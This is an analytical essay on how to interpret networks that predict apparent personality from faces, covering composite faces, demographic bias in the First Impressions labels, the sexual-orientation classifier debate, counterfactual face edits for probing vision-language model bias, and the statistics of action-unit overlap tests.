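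A common way to do the last step is to move every point p in a triangle to p′ = Ap + b, where A is a 2 × 2 matrix and b is a shift. A and b contain six unknown numbers, and the triangle's three corners, with two coordinates each, give six equations, so the solution is unique. After this warp, all the mouths lie in the same place, and the average has a recognisable mouth instead of a blur. Differences in face shape between groups remain in the template.

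The experimenters repeated the procedure for the lowest scores and the other traits, and made separate composites of the women and the men in the selected videos. They then made a second set from videos selected by the predictions of their network, Deep Impression. The composites made from labels show only whom the raters found extraverted, because they involve no network.

### What the average faces look like

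For every trait, the high-scoring composites were brighter and more colourful than the low-scoring ones and had more positive expressions. In the composites that mixed men and women, high-scoring faces looked more female and low-scoring faces more male. This difference was stronger in the composites made from labels than in those made from predictions. Composites of different traits at the same level differed much less, as expected when the labels correlate so strongly.

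Güçlütürk and colleagues compared the composites by eye, which makes some of the differences hard to judge. They found, for example, that high-scoring female composites had more contrast than low-scoring ones. But contrast also depends on how many faces are averaged and how similar they are, because averaging blurs features that don't line up. If a group of 100 videos contains 75 women, the female composite uses three times as many frames as the male one. Some of the 100 clips may also show the same vlogger.

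Composites also lose information. Glasses, beards and fringes become faint shadows unless most people in the group have them in the same place. If half of a group grins and the other half looks stern, the composite has a mild smile that nobody in the group has.

### What varies together

The high-scoring composites made from predictions are brighter, but this may be because bright pictures tend to show smiling people, rather than because brightness itself raises the network's score.

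A simple model makes this precise. Let x be a list of a face's features, such as smile and brightness, with average μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary together. Suppose the network computes a score s = w·x, where w contains the weights it gives to the features. If the features follow a bell curve, the average features of the people with score s are

E[x | s] = μ + Σw · (s − μ_s) / σ_s²

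where μ_s and σ_s are the mean and standard deviation of the scores. The difference between a high-scoring and a low-scoring composite is therefore proportional to Σw. What the network uses is w. Here are two invented networks whose inputs are smile and brightness, each with a standard deviation of 1:

| | Weights (smile, brightness) | Correlation of smile and brightness | Difference between composites (smile, brightness) |
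|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1, 0 | 0.6 | 1, 0.6 |
| Network B | 1, −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75, 0 |

Differences between high- and low-scoring composites do not reliably show which properties affect a network's scores. Brightness does not affect Network A's scores, but its high-scoring composite is clearly brighter than its low-scoring one. Network B gives lower scores to bright faces, but its two composites are equally bright because it also gives higher scores to smiling people, who tend to sit in better light.

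Composite faces also make weak relationships look strong, because they show only the extremes. For example, the correlation of 0.21 between being female and labelled extraversion accounts for only about 4% of the variance. About 55% of the people in First Impressions are women. If the scores follow a bell curve, we would expect about 75 women among the 100 clips with the highest labels and about 34 among the 100 with the lowest. Composites of these two groups will look female and male respectively, even though gender is a poor guide to an individual's label.

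The gender difference is weaker in the composites made from predictions than in those made from labels, which suggests that Deep Impression did not amplify the difference in its labels. Counting the women in each group of 100 would have been a better test than looking at the composites.

### Gender in the labels

The table combines two analyses of the First Impressions labels. The correlations come from Escalante and colleagues, and the percentages from Jacques Junior and colleagues, who examined only pairs of a man and a woman.

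| Label | Correlation with being female | Workers chose the woman | Woman has the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.169 | 53.6% | 59.6% |
| Conscientiousness | 0.081 | 52.1% | 54.5% |
| Extraversion | 0.207 | 55.3% | 61.6% |
| Agreeableness | −0.023 | 49.7% | 48.4% |
| Neuroticism (reversed) | 0.054 | 51.4% | 52.7% |
| Interview | 0.069 | 51.8% | 53.6% |

The last two columns describe the same pairs before and after the organisers converted the workers' choices into scores. For extraversion, the woman's lead over the man grew from about 11 percentage points to 25. After the conversion, the man scored higher in 36.7% of pairs, and the woman scored higher in all the others except ties.

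Part of this growth is unavoidable, because the two percentages measure different things. Suppose every woman's hidden friendliness score were 0.21 higher than every man's. By the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula, workers would choose the woman only 55% of the time, but she would have the higher score in 100% of pairs. Even a perfect conversion would increase the percentage, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that the hidden scores exaggerate the difference between women and men. But a network trained on the scores still learns from labels that rank women above men more often than the workers did.

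These figures don't show why women got higher labels. The raters may have judged the same behaviour differently in women and men, or the women in these videos may have smiled more, spoken more warmly or used better lighting.

### Ethnicity, age and attractiveness

African-American people received lower labels on all five traits, with correlations between −0.05 and −0.10. Escalante and colleagues also found that African-American people got an above-average interview score 44% of the time, compared with 54% for white people and 56% for Asian people. The estimate for Asian people is less certain because they make up only 3% of the people in the dataset.

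The difference between women's and men's average personality labels varies with ethnicity. *On the Effect of Observed Subject Biases in Apparent Personality Analysis*, by Pérez Principi, Palmero and colleagues (2019), lists average labels for each combination of gender and ethnicity. White women averaged 0.60 for openness and white men 0.54, but African-American women and men both averaged 0.52. For extraversion, women averaged 0.07 higher than men among white people and 0.02 higher among African-American people. A composite of all women would mostly show the pattern for white women, because 86% of the people in the dataset are white.

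The effect of age also depends on gender. Among people of working age, the share of women with an above-average interview score peaks at 19 to 24 and then falls, while the share of men keeps rising. Escalante and colleagues also report a positive correlation between age group and interview score for both men (0.126) and women (0.074). The positive correlation for women is hard to reconcile with a decline after 24, although the low scores of teenagers may partly explain it. BU-NKU, the winning system of 2017, reproduced the pattern for men, but its predictions for women peaked somewhat later than the labels, at 25 to 32.

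Jacques Junior and colleagues found a similar pattern in workers' choices between white people of the same gender. Workers tended to prefer older men, except on openness and extraversion, and younger women on almost everything. They also favoured the more attractive person, especially when the difference was large and both were women. Neural networks estimated age and attractiveness from the videos. The attractiveness network was trained on ratings by 60 volunteers aged 18 to 27, so its estimates reflect the tastes of people like them.

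### Giving the network the attributes

If raters respond to these attributes, a network might predict their impressions better when it receives the attributes directly. Pérez Principi and colleagues tested this by adding separate networks that estimate facial expression, attractiveness, age, gender and ethnicity from the cropped face. A final layer combined their outputs with features of the whole picture.

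Facial expression helped most, followed by attractiveness and age. Gender helped a little overall but made the extraversion predictions slightly worse, and ethnicity lowered the average accuracy. All the differences were tiny. Average accuracy was 0.9152 with expression and 0.9148 with attractiveness. Combining the picture with expression, attractiveness and age did slightly worse on average than using the picture alone, and the final model reached 0.9167 only with sound added.

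An improvement in these results indicates that the original network had missed something useful. The results don't rank the attributes by how much the network relied on them. The picture already contains the person's expression, so if the network had learned to recognise a smile perfectly, a second smile detector would add nothing, however much the score depended on smiles.

Pérez Principi and colleagues also compared the 10% of people with the highest labels on each trait with the 10% with the lowest. People labelled as extraverted, open or agreeable looked happy more often. Anger, disgust, fear and sadness were more frequent among people with low labels on almost every trait. This agrees with the happier composites and has the same limitation, since it only describes what occurs together in the labels.

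### The dispute over sexual orientation

The best-known argument over how to read composites concerns the prediction of sexual orientation rather than personality. Wang and Kosinski (2018), in *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation from facial images*, used 35,326 photographs from a dating website. They passed each face through VGG-Face, the network DAN+ also started from, and trained a simple classifier on the output. Given one photograph of a gay man and one of a heterosexual man, the classifier identified the gay man 81% of the time. It was right 71% of the time for women. Human judges were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women.

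Wang and Kosinski masked parts of the photographs to find out what the classifier used, and found that it relied on the face and very little on the background. They also averaged the faces that the classifier considered most and least likely to be gay. The composites of gay men had narrower jaws, longer noses and larger foreheads, which the essay *Deep Physiognomy* summarises as "gender-atypical". The composites of lesbians had larger jaws and smaller foreheads than those of heterosexual women.

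Wang and Kosinski considered this consistent with the prenatal hormone theory, which holds that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and face shape. They also noted differences in grooming, such as facial hair and make-up. Critics saw the work as a revival of physiognomy, the practice of judging people's character from their features. According to McGill University, physiognomy gained mass attention in the late 1700s through the books of the Swiss theologian Johann Lavater.

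Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell (2018) gave a different explanation in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* They surveyed 8,000 Americans about their appearance and habits. Using the answers to seven yes-or-no questions about things such as eyeshadow, hair length and glasses, they could identify the lesbian in a pair of women about 70% of the time, nearly matching the classifier's 71% without any information about face shape. They also argued that camera angle can explain the apparent differences in face shape. A photograph taken from below enlarges the jaw and shrinks the forehead, and heterosexual men may take more of their pictures from that angle.

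A composite can't show which of these explanations is right. Its template records where the jaw appears in a flat picture, which depends on both the bone and the camera. Masking can't separate the explanations either, because eyeshadow and the shape of the eye are in the same part of the image. The survey shows that grooming could account for much of the classifier's success in classifying women, but not that the classifier used it.

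*A Replication Study: Machine Learning Models Are Capable of Predicting Sexual Orientation From Facial Images* (Leuner, 2019) replicated the main result with 20,910 new photographs from dating websites. The neural network was right for 68% of the men and 77% of the women, so this time it did better on women. Its predictions did not change when people deliberately altered their make-up, glasses, facial hair or head position, and head position did not correlate with sexual orientation. These findings count against the camera-angle explanation, at least for these photographs.

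But a model that received only heavily blurred faces still reached 63% for men and 72% for women. Blurring removes fine detail and leaves mainly colour, brightness and rough outlines, which depend heavily on lighting and styling. Leuner left open how much of the result comes from face shape and how much from grooming, presentation and lifestyle. The replication therefore confirms that dating photographs contain information about orientation, which the critics had not denied, but it doesn't establish the biological interpretation.

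### Changing one attribute

Editing is an experiment on the picture. A researcher takes a face x, makes one version with an attribute and one without it, and compares the network's scores. Over N faces, the average effect is

effect = (1/N) Σ [f(x_i with the attribute) − f(x_i without it)]

The original and edited photos show the same person in the same room and light, so none of these can explain a difference in the network's prediction. A composite of smiling people lacks this control. A good edit also looks natural, unlike a grey patch, and it tests a named attribute instead of a region of the image. The attribute can be as broad as apparent age or as narrow as one facial movement.

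Researchers need a way to produce such pictures. Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues (2022) developed one in *Deep models of superficial face judgments*. They started from a generative model that turns a list of numbers, z, into a realistic face. People then made more than a million judgements of generated faces on over 30 attributes, including trustworthiness and age. For each attribute, a linear model can predict the average judgement from z:

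r = w·z + b

To make a face look more trustworthy by an amount β, one changes its numbers to

z′ = z + β · w / ‖w‖²

and generates the picture again. Inserting z′ into the first formula confirms that the predicted rating rises by exactly β.

This edit may change other attributes too. Suppose z has only two numbers, and the weights are (2, 1) for trustworthiness and (1, 0) for smiling. Raising trustworthiness by 1 adds (0.4, 0.2) to z, which also raises smiling by 0.4. To prevent this, one can remove the part of the trustworthiness direction that points along the smiling direction. This leaves (0, 1), and one step in that direction raises trustworthiness by 1 without changing the smile rating. The correction works only for attributes that have been measured, and only to the extent that the linear model is right.

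The edits also average the judgements of many raters, who may disagree. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes a study that built a separate model for each participant. One participant's trustworthy face was that of a smiling, middle-aged white woman with big eyes, while another's was that of an older, rather stoic Asian woman.

### Multimodal models

Most recent experiments with edited faces test general-purpose models that process images and text. Nobody trained these models specifically to score personality, but their training data contain many human judgements of people. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (2024) examines CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions, and links their facial impression bias to the size of the training data and to how widely people share an impression.

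*Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (2024) reports an experiment in which researchers changed one attribute of a face at a time and measured the effect on CLIP's social judgements. Facial expression affected these judgements more than age did, and lighting affected them as much as age. A difference in lighting between photographs of older and younger people could therefore look like an age bias. The effects also depended on the combination of attributes, with the most extreme values for Black women.

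In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (2026), Lehr, Lothe and Banaji ran 13 experiments with nearly 8,000 trials, using faces that differed in how trustworthy or competent people find them. GPT-4o's judgements reliably followed the human impressions, even for primate faces. Faces also influenced its answers about murder and human trafficking, and about whom to hire or fund. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same patterns, usually more strongly.

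Dolan (2026) reported these results for the news site PsyPost in *Popular AI models use arbitrary facial features to predict criminality*. The features are arbitrary as evidence of character, but people respond to them too. The experiments show that the models' judgements match human impressions, but they don't isolate the effect of any single feature, because a face that people find trustworthy may differ from another in its mouth, brows and apparent gender all at once.

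A model can also rank faces much as people do and still give them the wrong scores. In *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini overrate facial attractiveness compared to human judges* (2026), Dolan describes chatbots that did this, rating the faces as more attractive than people did.

### Editing only race and gender

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, began with 48 photographs of people at work, eight for each of six occupations. They used an image generator to edit each face into ten versions, a man and a woman from each of five racial groups, and instructed it to keep the background, clothes, pose, expression and approximate age. They compared the 480 edited pictures with each other and left out the originals, so artefacts common to all edits largely cancel.

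In the first task, a model received two versions of the same photograph and chose the person who seemed to earn more, who seemed better educated or whom it would be more comfortable to ask for directions. For income, the models chose male versions more often, and one group won more than 90% of comparisons in 59% to 79% of the pairings between groups, depending on the model. For directions, they chose female versions more often, and results this one-sided occurred in only 3% to 28% of pairings.

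The prompt instructed the models to approximate how people in society might judge others, even if those judgements reflect stereotypes. A model that can reproduce a stereotype but would never apply it otherwise would therefore give the same answers as one that would.

Two further tasks did not include this instruction. In the first, the models estimated a person's salary from the picture, and they still gave higher estimates for men than for women. In the second, they recommended salaries for job applicants based on an occupation, a short biography and a portrait. Chen and colleagues combined 80 portraits with 50 biographies for each occupation, making 24,000 cases in all. Changing only the face could shift the recommended salary. The size and direction of the shift depended on the model and the occupation, and some models gave non-white chief executives much lower salaries.

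They also compared the edited pictures with ordinary photographs from an earlier benchmark, measuring how far Gemini's answers about each group diverged from the overall distribution. Its salary estimates for Black people diverged by 19.4 on the paper's scale with ordinary photographs and 3.9 with edited ones. Much of the apparent effect of race in ordinary photographs may come from clothes and surroundings, although the two sets also show different people. Gemini's education estimates for Black people diverged more with the edited pictures (4.9 against 2.5), so ordinary photographs can also hide an effect.

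### Editing small visual cues

In *StylisticBias*, Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) tested smaller changes, such as glasses, tattoos and messy hair. They generated 500 artificial faces that varied in age, gender, ethnicity and body type, then made about 50 versions of each face, with one change per version. After removing changes that were hard to notice or implausible, they had 15,726 pictures.

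Six models then answered 25 questions about each picture, choosing between two descriptions each time, such as "extraverted" and "introverted" or "wealthy" and "poor". Each model answered every question 12 times, with different orderings and random seeds. The experimenters calculated how often each model chose the favourable word and subtracted the figure for the unedited face. A shift of +0.05 means that an edit made the model choose the favourable word 5 percentage points more often.

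The average shift across all questions and models was about +0.05 for clothing, +0.04 for facial hair, between +0.03 and +0.04 for glasses, about −0.02 for hairstyles and almost zero for piercings. Individual clothing styles had much larger effects than the average for clothing. The typical effect was 0.17 for worn or distressed clothes and 0.12 for formal business clothes, in opposite directions.

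The effects were largest for "stylish" (+0.24) and "wealthy" (+0.11), and near zero for "honest", "loyal" and "trustworthy". This may partly explain why the average over all 25 questions is so small.

Averaging over people can also hide effects that differ between groups. Multiple piercings lowered the chance of a favourable word by 2.3 points for men and raised it by 1.1 points for women, so the two effects nearly cancel when averaged. Smart casual clothes raised the chance by 8 points for young people and 17 points for old people.

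Kolli and colleagues analysed 34 attributes and emphasise that about 15 of them account for nearly 80% of the total shift. If all 34 had equal effects, 15 would account for 44%, so the effects are concentrated, but less than the paper's subtitle, "A Few Human Visual Cues Drive Most Social Biases", suggests.

### Edits that change more than intended

An edited face shows the effect of one attribute only if the others stay the same. In *StylisticBias*, the clothing pictures show the whole body, while the unedited faces show only the head and shoulders. The shift for clothing therefore combines the effect of the clothes with that of the wider view, which also makes body shape more visible. Comparing two kinds of clothes avoids this problem, because both pictures show the whole body. For thin people, the shift was +0.09 for business clothes and −0.18 for worn clothes. This difference of 0.27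 can't come from the framing unless the framing varied between the styles.

*StylisticBias* also compares edited pictures with unedited ones from another image generator, so any trace of editing could add to the shift. The near-zero result for piercings and accessories suggests that such traces have little effect on average. A stricter control would be to have the editing generator redraw the face without changing any attribute.

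Chen and colleagues measured the unintended changes in their pictures. The average difference between two versions of a photograph was 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it. If these are averages per pixel, as seems likely, the total change is greater outside the face than inside when the face fills less than about 13% of the picture, because the area outside is so much larger.

In 12.1% of the versions, the expression also differed from the usual one for that photograph, for example neutral instead of smiling. When the experimenters excluded these versions, the results on whom the models would ask for directions correlated at 0.94 with the original ones, so the overall pattern remained similar. But the check distinguished only smiling, neutral and serious faces. It would not detect a slightly wider smile, which could still affect the judgement because expression strongly influences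 CLIP.

Another complication is that the edits changed the gender of the face but left the body and clothes as they were. The gap between men's and women's estimated salaries was 11% when the face matched the original person's gender and 15% when it didn't. The mismatch may have widened the gap, which was already present without it.

Some unintended changes are part of the attribute itself. Editing a man's face into a woman's changes the jaw, brows and skin, and often the hair. An edit can't hold all of these constant and still change the apparent gender. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of all the features the image generator changes to make a face look like a woman's, and some of these changes may reflect stereotypes. As a partial check, Chen and colleagues used several generators for the questions about salary and education and found similar patterns.

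Networks also differ in their sensitivity to incidental changes. According to *Deep Physiognomy*, Keles and colleagues (2021) altered the colours or brightness of face pictures or removed the hair. The accuracy of predicted social judgements fell by an average of 0.28 with features from object-recognition networks, but by only 0.05 with features from face-recognition networks. An editing artefact might therefore affect a personality regressor that started from an object-recognition network more than one that started from VGG-Face.

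Even a harmless edit can change a model's answer. When Chen and colleagues mirrored their pictures from left to right, the model changed its estimate of education for 9% of the pictures and of salary for 18%, although the overall differences between groups did not change significantly. A changed answer after one edit to one person's picture is therefore weak evidence that the edited attribute caused the change.

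## What does a correlation with facial action units establish?

A researcher can measure people's facial movements and check whether they correlate with the network's scores, without editing any faces. Ventura and colleagues did this in 2017, and also looked for units inside the network that respond to particular movements. These measurements take little effort because software can make them on existing videos. But a smile can correlate with a high score for many reasons, only some of which involve the network responding to the smile.

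### Numbered movements

The Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen developed in the 1970s, breaks facial expressions down into numbered movements called action units (AUs). AU12, the lip corner puller, draws the corners of the mouth up, and AU15, the lip corner depressor, draws them down. AU4 lowers the brows, AU6 raises the cheeks, AU25 parts the lips and AU26 drops the jaw. A broad smile usually combines AU6 and AU12. The system describes movements, not feelings, so the upward pull of the lip corners is coded AU12 in both a joyful smile and a nervous one.

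Coding videos by hand is slow, so most researchers use software. The best-known program is OpenFace, which Ventura and colleagues used in its first version, from 2016. *SAMM Long Videos* (2019) and *OpenAHBU* describe how its successor, OpenFace 2.0, processes a frame:

1. It finds the face and locates landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and mouth.
2. It rotates, shifts and scales the face to a standard position.
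3. It divides the face into small cells and counts the directions of the brightness edges in each cell. A smile changes these counts because it bends the line of the lips and deepens the folds beside the mouth.
4. It compresses the counts and combines them with measurements of the face's shape.
5. Simple trained models convert the result into the presence of 18 action units and the intensity of 17, on a scale from 0 to 5.

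From a single frame, OpenFace can't easily distinguish a raised mouth corner from one that always sits high, so it has a mode for videos that calibrates its estimates to each person. This mode could still go wrong if somebody smiles throughout a 15-second clip, because the smile would look like their normal face.

*OpenFace 3.0* (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) replaced the separate models with one deep network. For each face, the network computes a list of numbers for every action unit, compares the lists, and adjusts each one according to the others it resembles. This can improve the estimates, since some movements usually occur together, but it also means that the estimates are not independent. A strong AU12 could raise the estimate for AU6 even if the cheeks have hardly moved.

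### How well the software detects them

Researchers usually measure detection with the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of the software's detections that are right) with recall R (the share of real movements that it detects):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose human coders find AU15 in 100 of 1,000 frames. If the software also marks 100 frames, but only 40 of them correctly, its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.40.

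*OpenAHBU* compares several programs on six datasets. These are its F1 scores, averaged over action units:

| Dataset | Setting | OpenFace 2.0 | OpenFace 3.0 | OpenAHBU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP4D | Controlled | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| DISFA | Controlled | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| CK+ | Controlled | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| CASME2 | Controlled | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| RAF-AU | Everyday | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
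| AFFW-AU | Everyday | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.53 |

OpenFace 2.0 scores 0.40 and 0.33 on the two everyday datasets, which are the closest to video blogs. OpenAHBU does better, but its developers trained it on other parts of the same six datasets, which gives it an advantage.

The scores also depend heavily on who runs the test. Hu and colleagues report 0.53 for OpenFace 2.0 on BP4D, rather than 0.70, and 0.59 to 0.62 for their own OpenFace 3.0, rather than 0.28. Different choices of frames, action units and thresholds may explain part of the discrepancy. To find out how well a detector works on vlogs, a researcher would have to code a sample of vlogs by hand.

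The intensity of an action unit is harder to estimate than its presence. *Facial movement synergies and Action Unit detection from distal wearable Electromyography* (2020) cites scores for several algorithms of between 0.45 and 0.57 for presence and between 0.21 and 0.41 for intensity. In the *OpenAHBU* comparison, OpenFace 2.0 reaches an intraclass correlation of about 0.68 with human intensity ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That figure comes from two datasets recorded in controlled settings, but the experiments by Ventura and colleagues rely on intensity estimates from videos that people recorded at home.

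### Three claims about a smile

Suppose that AU12 correlates with extraversion in some experiment. Depending on what the researcher measured, this could support three different claims:

- AU12 goes with the label, meaning that observers rate people who smile as more extraverted.
- AU12 goes with a unit inside the network, meaning that the unit is more active when people smile.
- The network uses AU12, meaning that its score would change if the smile changed and everything else stayed the same.

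Studies of video blogs had supported the claim about labels before deep networks were used in the field. In their 2018 survey, Jacques Junior and colleagues credit Joan-Isaac Biel and Daniel Gatica-Perez with pioneering the study of personality impressions in vlogs. Ventura and colleagues cite *FaceTube*, a 2012 paper by Biel, Lucía Teijeiro-Mosquera and Gatica-Perez, as showing a significant correlation between facial expressions and personality impressions. In First Impressions, people with high extraversion labels also look happy more often. These findings describe the observers and the people they watched, and they hold whether or not anyone trains a network on the labels.

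As with the average faces, a network could reproduce this correlation by responding to something that goes with smiling, such as brighter light.

Finding a unit that responds to smiles doesn't settle the matter either, because correlations don't pass reliably along a chain. Let r_au be the correlation of an action unit with a network unit, and r_us that of the network unit with the score. The correlation of the action unit with the score can then lie anywhere in this range:

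r_au · r_us ± √((1 − r_au²)(1 − r_us²))

If smiling has a correlation of 0.5 with the unit, and the unit has a correlation of 0.5 with the scores, then the correlation between smiling and the scores can be anywhere within 0.25 ± 0.75, or from −0.5 to 1. People who smile more could therefore tend to have lower scores, even though both correlations with the unit are positive.

### Units for eyes, noses and mouths

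Ventura and colleagues first located where in the face each unit responds. The network they had trained on cropped, aligned faces has 512 units in its last convolutional layer. For each unit, they took the 50 images that activated it most and recorded the position of the strongest response in each. Because the faces were aligned, they could divide the average face into a 14 by 14 grid and mark the cells that belong to the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth. A unit whose strongest response fell on the mouth in 45 of its 50 images would count as a good mouth detector.

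Ventura and colleagues found units that matched each of the four regions and displayed the best five for each. They also added up the positions of the strongest responses over all the units in each convolutional layer. These responses were spread over the face in early layers and concentrated on the eyes, nose and mouth in later ones. By looking through the images, they identified some units that respond to eyes with glasses.

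Ventura and colleagues conclude that their network developed detectors for parts of the face without labels for these parts in the training data. This is correct, but the detectors may have developed before the network was trained on personality. It started from VGG-Face, which had already learned to recognise people, and detectors for eyes and noses are useful for that too. Running the same analysis on the original VGG-Face would show which units changed in the personality training.

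The positions also give little information about what a unit responds to. A unit that peaks at the mouth might respond to a smile, red lipstick, a moustache or visible teeth. The positions are approximate too, because one position in this layer can draw on an area roughly 200 pixels across, and the face crops are only 224 pixels wide. A unit that peaks at the mouth can therefore also respond to the cheeks and eyes, although pixels near the centre of the area usually affect the unit most.

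### The overlap test

Ventura and colleagues tested whether network units respond to specific facial movements. They used OpenFace to estimate the intensity of 17 action units in each of 2,000 frames from the test set. For AU12, they listed the 50 frames with the highest intensity and, for each of the 512 network units, the 50 frames that activated it most. They then kept the network unit whose list shared the most frames with the AU12 list.

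If the lists were unrelated, each of the 50 frames on one list would have a chance of 50 in 2,000 of being on the other. The expected overlap is therefore

50 × 50 / 2,000 = 1.25 frames

The best match for AU12 was unit 108, with an overlap of 10 frames, eight times the chance level. The best match for AU15 was unit 220, also with an overlap of 10 frames, and the best match for AU23, the lip tightener, was unit 475, with 9.

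An overlap of 10 would be extraordinary for a unit chosen in advance. The probability that two unrelated lists share at least k frames is

P = Σ C(50, i) · C(1950, 50 − i) / C(2000, 50), summed from i = k to 50

Here C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. For k = 10, P is about 0.00000018. But Ventura and colleagues searched 512 units for the best match, and with so many attempts, some large overlaps will occur by luck. They therefore calculated the probability that at least one of the 512 units does this well:

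p = 1 − (1 − P)^512

The term (1 − P)^512 is the probability that all 512 units fall short, if the units are independent. The table shows both formulas applied to every result.

| Best overlap | Action units | P, one unit | p, best of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | AU12, AU15 | 0.00000018 | 0.00009 |
| 9 | AU23 | 0.0000021 | 0.001 |
| 7 | AU2, AU5, AU10, AU20, AU26 | 0.00017 | 0.09 |
| 6 | AU1, AU4, AU6, AU9, AU14, AU17, AU25, AU45 | 0.0012 | 0.47 |
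| 5 | AU7 | 0.007 | 0.98 |

The correction matters most for an overlap of 6. For a single unit, this would happen by chance about once in 800 attempts, which looks convincing. In a search through 512 units, it happens almost half the time. (The paper prints 0.439 for this case, slightly below what its formula gives.)

Only AU12, AU15 and AU23 are significant at the usual 5% level. The published correction accounts for the 512 units but not for testing 17 action units. Multiplying the p-values by 17 corrects for this, and all three remain significant, with AU23 at about 0.02.

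The 14 other results don't rule out detectors for those movements in the network. By chance, only one or two of the 17 action units should reach an overlap of 7 or more, but eight did. The test may be too weak to confirm the smaller links individually. Noise in the OpenFace estimates also reduces the overlap by moving the wrong frames into the top 50.

An overlap of 10 out of 50 can also understate how well two measures agree. Suppose 250 of the 2,000 frames show a broad smile, and both OpenFace and a network unit score these 250 above all the others but rank them in unrelated orders. The expected overlap of the two top-50 lists is then 50 × 50 / 250 = 10, even though both detect smiles perfectly. Comparing the values over all 2,000 frames would use far more of the data than comparing only the extremes.

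### Several clips of one person

The formula for P treats the 2,000 frames as independent, as if each showed a different person. But many clips in First Impressions come from the same source video. If the organisers divided the clips at random, around half of the test clips share their source video with another test clip.

If a vlogger who is always grinning appears in two test clips and one is among the 50 strongest for AU12, the other probably is too. Her clips will probably also rank together for the network unit, particularly if it responds to something fixed, such as the shape of her face. The two clips can then add 2 to the overlap, although they provide little more evidence than one.

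A deliberately extreme case shows how much this could matter. Suppose the test set consisted of 1,000 people with two interchangeable clips each. The two lists of 50 frames would then be lists of 25 people, and an overlap of 10 frames would be an overlap of 5 people. With 1,000 people and lists of 25, the same formulas give a p-value of about 0.12 instead of 0.00009, and even the results for AU12 and AU15 would no longer be significant.

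The real dependence between clips is weaker, because many test clips are the only one from their source video and people change their expression between clips. The true p-values therefore probably lie between these figures. Keeping one clip per source video would remove most of the dependence.

Repeated clips also make an overlap harder to interpret. If four of the ten shared frames show the same woman, unit 108 may be responding to her face, glasses or lipstick rather than to her smile. This is a realistic concern because the network was first trained to recognise faces.

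### Predicting personality from action units alone

In their last experiment, Ventura and colleagues replaced the network with a linear model trained to predict the trait scores from the 17 action-unit intensities. Its average accuracy was about 0.886. They list this figure directly below the face network's 0.912 in their conference slides. The 17 intensities appear to predict the scores almost as well as the face image does.

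The constant predictor already reaches 0.881, so the figures look different as error reductions:

| Model | Accuracy | Average error | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant predictor | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0% |
| 17 action units | 0.886 | 0.114 | 4% |
| Face network | 0.912 | 0.088 | 26% |

The comparison should be fair, because Ventura and colleagues describe the same official split for which Escalante and colleagues report the constant predictor's result. The accuracies are rounded, so the 4% could be between about 3% and 5%. In any case, the improvement from the action units is only about a sixth of the network's.

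Models that receive only a transcript do about as well. Escalante and colleagues tested one that counts the 5,000 most frequent words, excluding very common ones such as "the", and another that uses a pretrained language network. The first had an accuracy of 0.884 and the second 0.887.

Ventura and colleagues write that their result indicates the influence of action units on trait judgements. The result shows that the software's estimates contain a little information about the labels. The experiment does not use the personality network, so this finding is about the labels. They also describe action units as cues that unfold over time, but a linear model of intensities does not capture the order or speed of movements.

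Expressions may contain more information than the 4% suggests. *PersEmoN* (Zhang, Peng and Winkler, 2018) trained one network for both emotion and apparent personality. A small additional network then predicted the five traits from only two emotion scores, valence (how pleasant an expression is) and arousal (how excited or calm it is). Its accuracy was 0.903, an error reduction of about 18%. The part of the main network that predicts personality directly reached 0.916, an error reduction of 29%.

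Several things could explain why the two "emotion" scores in *PersEmoN* predict personality so much better than 17 action units. The small network that receives the scores can learn curved relationships, and its input is averaged over ten frames per video. The five personality labels also overlap so heavily that one or two numbers can capture much of what is predictable. A less favourable explanation is that the personality labels shaped the "emotion" scores, which might then contain information about age, gender or grooming. Zhang, Peng and Winkler trained all the parts together, and they attribute some of the improvement to training signals that reach the shared layers. Repeating the experiment with scores from a separately trained emotion network would show how much expression contributes by itself.

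### Speech, gender and measurement error

Everyone in First Impressions is talking, and speech moves the mouth. Vowels part the lips and lower the jaw (AU25 and AU26), an "ee" stretches the lips (AU20), and a "p" or "b" presses them together. If OpenFace measures a frame mid-word, it may record a movement unrelated to emotion. People who talk more or faster will also have different average AU intensities. If observers find talkative people extraverted, AU25 will correlate with extraversion even if parted lips don't themselves affect the observers' judgments.

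The overlap test gives little sign that speech dominates the network's last layer, since AU25 reached only 6 and AU26 only 7. But speech could still have affected the results for the lip movements that did reach significance.

Gender can also link an action unit to a score. Suppose, for illustration, that being female, which correlates at 0.21 with labelled extraversion, also correlates at 0.30 with AU12, because women smile more in these videos. If gender were the only connection between smiling and the label, AU12 and extraversion would correlate at

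0.30 × 0.21 ≈ 0.06

Gender could thus fully explain a correlation of 0.06, but only a small part of a correlation of 0.30. Another attribute could explain all of the 0.30 if it correlated with both variables at about 0.55, or several attributes could explain it together. The setting could be one of these attributes. An experienced vlogger might smile more and have better lights and a better camera, and observers might respond to any of these.

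Errors in the measurement can either hide a correlation or create one. Random errors hide it. If ρ is the reliability of the estimates, meaning the share of their variance that reflects real differences, the observed correlation is approximately

r_observed = r_true × √ρ

A true correlation of 0.30 shrinks to 0.25 if the reliability is 0.68, and to 0.18 if the reliability is 0.35, which is conceivable for home videos.

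Systematic errors can create a false correlation. OpenFace uses edges and face shape, and both change when the head tilts or the light comes from the side. A camera placed low on a desk might make the corners of the mouth look higher than they are. If that angle also makes people seem more confident, AU12 will correlate with the label even if nobody smiled.

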